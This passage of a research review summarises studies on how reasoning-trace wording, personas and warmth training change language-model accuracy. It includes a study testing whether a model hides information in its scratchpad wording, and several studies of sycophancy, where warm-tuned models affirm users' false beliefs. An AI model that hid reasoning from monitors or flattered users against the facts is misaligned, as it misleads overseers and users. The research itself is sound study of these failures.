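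Wang and Reid also had a model label the extra text in each longer trace without telling it which trace had the right answer. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was incorrect. Checking was more common in the correct longer traces, both for the DeepSeek models and for the other reasoning models. This suggests that extra tokens help when they contain a check, but the evidence is observational. Two traces that follow the same plan can still differ in content, because one may include a check that the other lacks. A model may also write more because it is trying to recover from a mistake, which would hide some of the benefit of length.

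### Rewriting a trace without changing its steps

For tighter control, Wang and Reid had models rewrite traces in a concise and a verbose form. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, gets 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The concise trace is three lines of arithmetic: 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, and 9 × 2. The verbose one narrates the same steps in full sentences. Two validators, a language model and a statistical classifier, checked that each rewrite preserved the original reasoning. The classifier used a graph of the calculations and worked only for arithmetic and algebra. The researchers then masked the numbers, gave the model under test the question and the rewritten trace, and had it complete "The answer is". The model therefore had to redo the arithmetic instead of copying the result.

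They tested four models on eight benchmarks. The verbose version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations according to at least one validator, and with the language-model validator the gains were typically 1 to 4 points. The count of 25 is less impressive than it sounds, because 20 of the combinations had two chances to come out positive. If verbosity made no difference and the two validators' results were independent, the expected number would be

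$$20\times\tfrac{3}{4}+12\times\tfrac{1}{2}=21$$

The confidence intervals are better evidence. With the language-model validator, 15 gains and 6 losses have 95% intervals that exclude zero, and chance alone would produce one or two such results in total. Verbosity therefore affects accuracy, sometimes for the worse. The largest gain was 27.6 points, for OLMo-2-7B on joining the last letters of words, and the largest loss was 20.6 points, for Qwen3-30B on tracking coin flips.

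The validators were also biased. The classifier rejected verbose rewrites more often than concise ones, and the language model did the reverse. When Wang and Reid kept only rewrites that both validators accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half.

Masking the numbers causes a bigger problem. It turns the concise toy trace into a row of placeholders joined by plus, minus and times signs, while the verbose trace still says that the boy acquires toys, gives some away and doubles the rest. The model under test therefore received traces with unequal content, even though their content was equal when the validators compared their steps. This difference could explain some or all of the 1-to-4-point gain.

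The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. In a stress test with what Wang and Reid call maximum redaction, the benefit of verbosity grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size on four arithmetic benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B on the word-problem set SVAMP, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. This is good evidence that verbose traces do more than give the model extra numbers to copy, and it shows that ordinary words can convey the structure of a solution. But a trace reduced to placeholders has lost most of its content, so the result doesn't show that verbose wording is better when the content is the same.

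The rewrites also provide a weak test of whether a model benefits most from its own wording. On GSM8K, OLMo-2-7B gained 0.6 points from verbosity when it had written the rewrites itself and 4.1 points when Qwen3-32B had written them, which suggests it does not. But Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites were also longer, typically by 17% to 45%, and may have been better written.

### Filler text and damaged steps

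If traces help by adding computation, padding them should help too. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid had a model write out the steps of correct GSM8K solutions in about 19, 139 or 285 words. They also padded the 19-word version to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. Six models then answered about 1,100 questions using each version. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

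| Model | From the 19-word trace to the padded trace | From the padded trace to the 139-word trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The padding made little difference except for Mistral-7B, which gained 4.9 points. Replacing it with a fuller explanation of about the same length helped every model. Yet even the 19-word trace raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, so most of the benefit came from a bare statement of the steps. Changing one correct step to an incorrect one cost 5 to 20 points, which confirms that the models were using what the trace said. (Lanham and colleagues used similar edits in 2023 to study faithfulness.)

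The benefit of verbose wording did not extend to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. Two of four models were about 4 points less accurate with the 285-word traces than with the shortest traces.

Extra computation can still help. According to Wang and Reid, two research groups showed in 2024 that models can benefit from meaningless filler or pause tokens after special training. Ordinary models seem not to have learned to use them.

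Padding fails when a fuller explanation of similar length succeeds, so computation alone can't explain the improvement. Rewrites with the same steps also led to different accuracy, which content alone can't explain unless masking the numbers caused the difference. Wang and Reid conclude that most of the improvement comes from content and a little comes from good prose. The evidence for the effect of content is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of prose.

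The content of a trace also affects other models that are given it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same trace after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a trace raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 45% with an empty trace but 24% with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That small model scored 14% with its own trace and 34% with one from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ's style was presumably less familiar to the small model than its own, so for this task a better argument mattered more than familiar wording.

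### "Wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" when they change direction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found an average of 106 such words per response across 6,023 responses, and 37% of them were "wait". It argues that they can trap a model in loops of needless reflection. These words are the clearest informal feature of most reasoning traces, so several groups have tested whether the words themselves help.

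How often a word such as "wait" appears in right and wrong answers is a misleading guide to whether it helps. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model would start a new paragraph with a given word. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, the average probability for "Wait" was 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern. But hard problems give a model more reason to stop and reconsider, so "wait" could accompany errors without causing any. Hwang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

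They also found that "wait" has more than one use. The probability of the correct answer often jumped at one point in a trace. Before the jump, "wait" usually came with a change or extension to the argument. After the jump, it usually introduced another check of an answer the model had already reached, which may use tokens without changing anything.

Two studies from June 2025 banned words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from models' output and reached opposite conclusions. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much information a model's internal state held about the correct answer at each token. The estimate spiked at 0.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the model, and the words at these spikes were often "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Setting the probability of these words to zero substantially lowered accuracy on maths benchmarks, while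 banning the same number of other tokens made little difference. That comparison may exaggerate the words' importance, because a random token from a model's vocabulary is usually rare and banning it changes little text, whereas "so" and "wait" appear constantly.

Qian and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding one of the words when a model finished with tokens to spare and making it continue. On GSM8K this kept raising accuracy beyond a budget of 1,024 tokens, where the unmodified model levelled off. The model also reasoned for longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word itself or the extra reasoning helped.

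Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, banned a longer list of words that included "but", "check" and "verify". On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0% with 31% fewer tokens, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 66.7% to 64.4% with 14% fewer. The exam has 30 problems, so each change is less than one problem on average. In one example, Qwen3-32B still identified an invalid solution of an equation and tested its result in both original equations, and dropped only the repeated derivations. This model, at least, could check its work without the words that usually introduce a check.

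The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 points on the same exam. Their developers had trained them by distillation, which means training a "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher", but had trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning. This could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, because five of the six models in which Qian and colleagues measured information were also distilled. A distilled model copies its teacher's wording, as *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found by comparing word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1 and a student. Such a model may have learned to start a check only after "wait", so banning the word also prevents the check. But the distilled Qwen3 models were also smaller, and size alone might make a model less able to adapt to the ban.

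### Training on reworded traces

Rewording whole reasoning traces and then training a model on them tests the role of wording more thoroughly than banning words does. Roger (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* to check whether a model was hiding information in its wording. In principle, a model could use a bulleted list to mean one thing and a numbered list to mean another, and rely on that signal later.

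Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very close accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Even if paraphrasing removed only a fifth of any hidden signal, which is a pessimistic assumption, the whole signal would add about 7 points, while having a trace at all adds more than 50.

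The paraphrases also changed the register. Where an original had "Actually, hang on" before rechecking a calculation, the paraphrase had "This is wrong" before the same check. The student model trained on the more impersonal version did about as well, which is some of the best evidence that the checking matters more than the conversational phrase that introduces it. However, this evidence covers only one family of models and one subject, and both versions were in fluent English with standard mathematical notation.

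Roger's other tests suggest that less ordinary text does lower accuracy. Paraphrasing each trace in separate pieces made the style less consistent and lowered accuracy slightly. Deleting a random 5% of the words also lowered it slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Some of the deleted words were probably important, so style probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Training a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering worked poorly, as did training it on empty traces, so extra tokens alone again failed to replace reasoning.

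Some distillation studies give style a larger role. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, cite a 2025 experiment in which Lippmann and Yang wrote synthetic traces with the same framing throughout. Students that trained on these improved more than students that trained on complex reasoning from a stronger model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay wanted to use this dependence on style to stop competitors from copying a model. They altered the internal activations of a teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to push its replies towards one of four styles:

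- "Scratchpad" is informal thinking aloud that never goes back to correct a step.
- "Jargon" is dense, formal and technical.
- "Distractor" digresses into an irrelevant problem before returning to the question.
- "Dead-end" starts on a wrong path and then corrects itself.

The teacher stayed nearly as accurate as before, but students trained on a mixture of these styles scored about 6% to 11% lower on GSM8K. The distractor style was the most harmful on that benchmark. It lowered one student's accuracy by up to 32%, even though the teacher did better in it than in any other style. A trace that reaches the correct answer is therefore not always easy to learn from.

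Only the scratchpad and jargon styles mainly change the register, since the other two add digressions or mistakes. The scratchpad style harmed Llama-3.1-8B most on MATH problems, but the other student models did worst with dead ends. Students could learn from the traces again after a stronger model rewrote them in a plain and consistent tone, but the rewriting also removed irrelevant sentences, so the recovery can't be credited to tone alone. The rewritten distractor, dead-end and jargon traces were easier to learn from than before, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed.

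A mismatch with the student's own style may also be harmful. *Weasel* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that training a reasoning model on another model's traces could leave it worse than before. To address this, the study had the model write its own explanation for each correct action and trained it on that. The actions stayed the same, but the explanations could differ from the other model's in content as well as style. *TraceForge* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons of distilled models show which training data works better but don't isolate the style of the traces from other differences.

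Copying style also helps a student model only up to a point. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's replies sounded fluent and confident but remained weak on facts. A style of reasoning might help a model use what it knows, but it can't supply missing knowledge.

### Training on traces that don't fit the problem

Experiments on small models trained from scratch are the strongest challenge to the idea that content matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. They listed each cell the search considered or finished with, the number of steps taken to reach it, and its estimated distance from the goal. A program could therefore check every step of a model's trace.

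The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes, pairing each maze with the search record of a different one. Models trained on the swapped traces solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct ones, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Both groups did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Even the models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace and then a valid path.

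Differences in training may explain the apparent contradiction between this result and Wang and Reid's finding that one wrong step can lower scores by up to 20 points. In the maze experiment, a model could learn that the trace contained nothing useful and find the path by other means, perhaps using the extra computation that the trace allowed. Wang and Reid gave a wrong step to models trained on text in which the steps usually matter. A model can apparently learn to work without a meaningful trace, but that doesn't mean an existing model ignores the meaning of the trace it reads.

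The maze traces also have almost no register, since every line follows the same rigid format. They show that, in this setting, a consistent format can help even when the content is wrong, which fits both the computation and the familiar-style explanations. Evidence from ordinary language is similar but harder to interpret. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes question-answering experiments in which training on incorrect intermediate steps led to better final answers than training on correct ones. It also reports that R1's long, meandering traces produced the most accurate student models, although people rated those traces the hardest to understand.

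### Reasoning in code, comments, both or neither

Reasoning in code changes the language more than any of these. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with four other instructions, which told models to reason only in executable code, only in natural-language comments, in both, or not at all. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on problems from GSM8K, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

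Without a tight token limit, reasoning in comments usually worked as well as ordinary reasoning or better. Gemini scored 100% on GSM8K with comments and 89% with ordinary reasoning. Written reasoning still mattered on the tournament problems, where three of the models scored only 3% to 10% without it, although Gemini scored 50%.

Su and colleagues then cut the token budget to between 10% and 70% of what each model normally used in each condition. With a 30% budget, Gemini scored 43% on AIME with code and 0% with comments. The researchers suggest that half-finished code keeps more of its meaning than half-finished prose. However, code and comments had different token limits, because each budget was a share of the normal length for that condition. They also ran the code and took the answer from its output, so a computer did the arithmetic. A program that stops halfway usually won't run, which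 suggests that the successful ones had finished within the limit.

Mixing code and comments was never the best option under a tight budget, but the evidence that it does harm is weak. At a 30% budget, Grok scored 90% with code alone or comments alone, and 80% with both. These scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems, in which case the gap would be three problems.

A shortened trace sometimes did worse than no trace. With half its usual budget, DeepSeek scored 17% with ordinary reasoning and 53% when it answered directly. Su and colleagues think the incomplete reasoning misled the model. This is possible, since a bad trace strongly affected gpt-oss-20b, but they don't report how many replies ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

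## Expert personas and a warm manner

People often tell a chatbot to answer as an expert, and companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Either can change the register of a reply. An expert persona is an instruction in the prompt, so deleting it restores the original behaviour. Training a model to sound friendly changes its weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training, so it sounds friendly without being told to, and its other abilities may change too.

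### Telling a model that it is an expert

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested the common advice to open a prompt with a line such as "You are a lawyer". They tried 162 roles, including occupations and family members, on 2,410 MMLU questions with models from four families. No role gave significantly better accuracy than a prompt without one, and some roles lowered the accuracy of particular models. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't.

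Accuracy did rise significantly when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But methods for picking the role in advance often did no better than chance. That is what we would expect if roles merely reshuffled a model's guesses. On a question with four options, the chance that at least one of ten independent guesses is right is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10}\approx 0.94$$

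and with 162 guesses it is almost 1. The gain from picking afterwards is therefore not evidence that the right role brings out hidden knowledge.

Personas seem to change answers more than ordinary rewording does. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets.

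Later work has not made expert personas look much more useful. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites 2025 tests of expert personas by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School among evaluations showing that the effects on accuracy can be small, uneven and hard to predict.

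### Personas based on identity

Demographic personas have had much larger effects. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave models 19 personas based on race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 datasets. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower, in relative terms, as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person". When asked directly, it replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. The persona "a human" made no significant difference, so assigning a persona did not by itself cause the drop.

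Much of the drop came from refusals, in which the model said that someone with this identity couldn't answer. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona. If the able-bodied persona got 65% of questions right, a 33% relative drop would leave the disabled persona with about 44% right and 56% wrong. The model would then be refusing about 33 questions in every 100 and getting 44 of the other 67 right, which is about the same accuracy as the able-bodied persona's.

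Refusals could therefore explain the whole drop for this persona. But Gupta and colleagues also report more reasoning errors when the model did not refuse. This fits the arithmetic if the model mostly refused hard questions, because without extra errors it should have scored above 65% on the easier ones that remained. One of their instructions was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, which invites stereotyping. GPT-4-Turbo scored significantly lower with 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

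A persona can also change the language of a reasoning trace. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models programming tasks in English, using personas with 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Text in the persona's native language often appeared in both the reasoning and the reply.

### The PRISM study

In March 2026, Hu, Rostami and Thomason proposed in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that personas help with some kinds of task and harm others. They tested six open-weight models with personas of three lengths, from a label of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") to a description of about 150.

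On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the short label and 66.3% with the long description. The researchers also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, with another model scoring the replies from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised the score by 0.65 for extracting information from text and by 0.60 for STEM, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding.

The proposed explanation is that models learn facts in pretraining, when they are trained to predict large amounts of text, and learn tone, format and how to follow instructions afterwards. A persona would then push the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more and produced the largest gains elsewhere, as this explanation predicts.

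The figures above seem to come mainly from Qwen2.5-7B, but the paper's full results cover five models. The changes below are for a persona matched to each category. MT-Bench changes are on a 10-point scale, and MMLU changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Coding | Extraction | STEM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.65 | +0.20 | +0.60 | −2.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.65 | −2.73 | −0.95 | −1.4 |
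| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.15 | +1.65 | +0.47 | −22.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | +0.60 | −0.81 | +0.40 | −2.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | +1.45 | −0.10 | +0.07 | −18.2 |

All five models lost accuracy on MMLU, and the three without reasoning training also did worse at coding. The gains are less consistent. Mistral-7B did worse at extraction and STEM, which should improve if the explanation is right. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, so the individual changes are very uncertain. Qwen's coding score, for example, fell from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0.

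Llama's 22-point loss on MMLU looks more like a scoring problem than a failure of memory. Its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The persona for those questions only described a helpful assistant. The miscellaneous subjects used the same persona, but their score fell by only 6.2 points. The researchers scored MMLU by probability ranking, so a bias towards one answer letter could have caused the drop. The models also wrote no reasoning on this test, so it can't show whether they reason worse in an expert's voice.

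For the two reasoning models, an expert persona helped about as much as an unrelated one. Every persona raised their average scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, the subjects that dominated their training data. Hu, Rostami and Thomason conclude that the scores rose because of the extra text in the prompt, not the expertise it described.

The researchers then trained personas into the weights with a method called PRISM. The model answers questions with and without a persona, compares the answers, and trains a small add-on to reproduce the persona answers it rated higher. A switch turns the add-on on or off for each question. With the switch, Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7% and its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. Without the switch, training lowered MMLU to 67.4%, so an expert persona can reduce accuracy when it is trained into the weights as well as when it is prompted.

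### Choosing the role and scoring the reply

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, came closer to testing a technical register, because their role prompts encouraged professional terminology. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a general expert role, or with one of 38 specialist roles. The researchers chose the specialist role either by its textual similarity to the question or by having another model pick from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including these four:

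| Quality | No role | General expert | Role chosen by similarity | Role chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |

Specialist roles made the replies seem deeper but less clear, and barely changed their accuracy. The unweighted average of the six qualities was 4.33 both with no role and with a role chosen by a model, so the better option depends on how much a user values depth and clarity, and on the type of question. Roles chosen by a model scored slightly higher on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but replies with no role scored higher on requests for an explanation (4.44 against 4.32). Choosing the role by similarity alone gave a slightly but significantly lower overall score than letting a model choose.

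The accuracy ratings came from a model that judged open-ended replies without known answers to compare them with. Replies written in specialist roles were also longer and had more caveats and jargon, and the model may have scored some of this as depth.

### Training models to sound warm

The most thorough study of models trained to adopt a particular manner is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). Sycophancy here means affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are true.

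The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to be warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warmer replies. They measured warmth by comparing a text's probability after a phrase such as "My friend said" with its probability after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models after the second pass.

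Warmth tuning raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and 4.9 on general trivia (TriviaQA). The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

The researchers also added sentences in which the user, for example, expressed sadness or stated a belief in a wrong answer. The table shows how much the warm models' error rate exceeded the original models' in each case.

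| Addition to the question | Extra errors, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Both versions of each model made more errors when the user stated a false belief, but the increase was larger for the warm versions.

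### Why the headline says 10 to 30 points

The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on unaltered questions is 7.43 points. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the range. None of the averages above exceeds 12.1 points, so the range probably describes the worse of the 360 combinations of model, test and added context (five models, four tests and 18 versions of each question). For a question with no added context, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

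That figure comes from a regression that controls for model and test. The plain average of the four increases is 6.8. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), compared the 11.9-point gap for sad users with 6.8 and said the gap had nearly doubled. The *Nature* version compares it with 7.43.

In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with per cent. If accuracy fell by 30 points, from 80% to 50% for example, the model would be 37.5% less accurate.

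### What the controls rule out

Length explains little of the gap. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals, and longer replies had slightly fewer errors. But adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Warmth-tuned models refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the original models did. They also scored about the same on MMLU and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

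To check whether any further training would also have raised error rates, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were always lower than the warm models' rates, significantly so in 79% of conditions. For these three models, the conversations and the training procedure can't by themselves explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

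The cold control isn't neutral, though. If cold rewriting can lower errors by 13 points, it may improve the replies in a way that hides damage caused by the training itself. A neutral control would train a model on the original replies.

Prompting for warmth, rather than training for it, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs.

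### A neutral control

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained each of three models with about 8 billion parameters twice, once on warm rewrites of the replies and once on the original replies, which was the missing control. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from before this training on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used. Each cell lists the result for the original replies first and the warm ones second.

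| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9, so warmth did not add to the average loss. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen lost 4 more points with warm replies than with the originals, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions.

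The damage nearly disappeared when the models were trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Warm replies then changed accuracy on these three tests by −3 to +2 points.

This is a serious objection to blaming warmth, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. The paper's main text doesn't discuss the cold control, in which three larger models were trained on the same kind of conversations and lost little or no accuracy. Small models may be easier to damage, and Llama-8b was also the only model to lose accuracy on MMLU in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave less room for a warm manner to affect the answer. Nobody seems to have trained versions of a large model on warm, cold and unaltered replies and compared all three in open conversation.

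### Reasoning, or willingness to contradict

Warm models could make more errors because they reason less well or because they avoid correcting users. Their stable GSM8K scores are evidence against a general loss of reasoning. An example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) looks more like reluctance to disagree. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

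However, a tendency to avoid contradicting the user can't explain the whole effect. The gap was already 7.43 points when the user had stated no belief, and a false belief widened it by only about 3.6 points. The warm models also did worse on trivia and medical questions, which, unlike many TruthfulQA and Disinfo questions, mostly don't contain a misconception to correct. Some of that loss may come from the kind of training damage that Shi and colleagues found.

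GSM8K is also a limited test of whether making a model warmer weakens its reasoning, because its exam-like questions give the model little occasion to be warm. Shi and colleagues found that increasingly strong requests for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's GSM8K score from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content kept the score within 1.1 points of the baseline. This suggests that an instruction to be warm can interfere with mathematical reasoning. But the effect isn't general, since Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 39.0% to 64.6% when a detailed prompt asked for warmth. The researchers think the detail in that prompt helped the model structure its reasoning.

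They also put questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. On GSM8K, the warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek lost 2 points each, while the original Llama gained 11 and the original DeepSeek lost 6. Warmth tuning therefore didn't make these models' arithmetic more sensitive to a user's emotions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, separated ability from agreement with the user more clearly. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model first answered 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions with no user opinion, then TruthfulQA questions with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

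| System prompt | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No persona | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and disagree gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree even against the facts | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The personas hardly changed the model's knowledge, but they greatly changed how readily it defended an answer. The 8.7% mostly measures obedience, since the prompt told the model to give in. The gentler persona is a better comparison with warmth tuning, and the model scored 15 points lower with it than with no persona. But that prompt also asked the model to look for reasons the user might be right. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they varied agreement and warmth together, so the result can't show that a warm tone alone would make the model give in.

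Shi and colleagues' smaller dataset offers some evidence that training a model's manner can affect its candour more than its knowledge. Warm training on the test-like examples barely changed factual accuracy, but it lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Training that used a firm, direct or warm tone depending on the subject gave higher MASK scores than uniform warmth in all three models. In the larger dataset, however, training on warm replies gave higher MASK scores than training on the original replies. The effect of warmth is therefore not consistent across the datasets, and MASK has only 125 questions.

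Personas in the prompt also have mixed effects. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. Yet for most models, playing a character often reduced sycophancy compared with having no persona, so a model's default manner may be more sycophantic than that of many characters.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found failure rates of 26% to 64%. Telling the models to prioritise accuracy made all eight worse at validating users when validation was appropriate. Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on those cases rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. Prompts that ask for accuracy can therefore also change a model's manner, which makes it hard to vary accuracy and manner separately.

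### Why warmth and agreement might go together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the association from people, who often soften the truth to be kind, and that human raters may reward warmth over correctness during training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) complicates the second explanation. It found that the signals in preference data were varied and largely appropriate, and traced the pressure towards sycophancy in training to how developers write the grading instructions for the model that acts as judge.

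*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for the association inside models. It represents warmth and compliance with harmful requests as two directions in a model's internal activations, and measures their alignment by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \mathbf{v}_{\text{warm}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{comply}}$$

If the cosine is high, training a model to be warmer also makes it more compliant. The cosine was high for Llama-3.1-8B but already low for the Mistral and Qwen models before any training, so this explanation fits Llama better. The explanation also concerns harmful requests, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in refusals of those. Agreeing that the Earth is flat may depend on something else.

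A simpler explanation is that the training data gave the model practice in agreeing with people as well as in sounding friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues defined warm language to include informal register and inclusive pronouns such as "we", but also empathy and validation. A rewritten reply can therefore keep every fact and still add a sentence telling users that they are right to think as they do, and the model was trained on thousands of such replies. Training one model on casual replies with no validation, and another on formal replies with plenty of it, would show whether casual language or validation raises the error rate.

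## How training changes the language of reasoning traces

Reinforcement learning can change how a model writes its reasoning traces without anyone choosing the new style, unlike training that deliberately makes a model sound warm. Language drift is a gradual change in the traces' vocabulary or grammar during training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 shows more severe drift, with fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

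### Why a reward for correct answers leaves wording free

In the simplest version of this training, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, its expected reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

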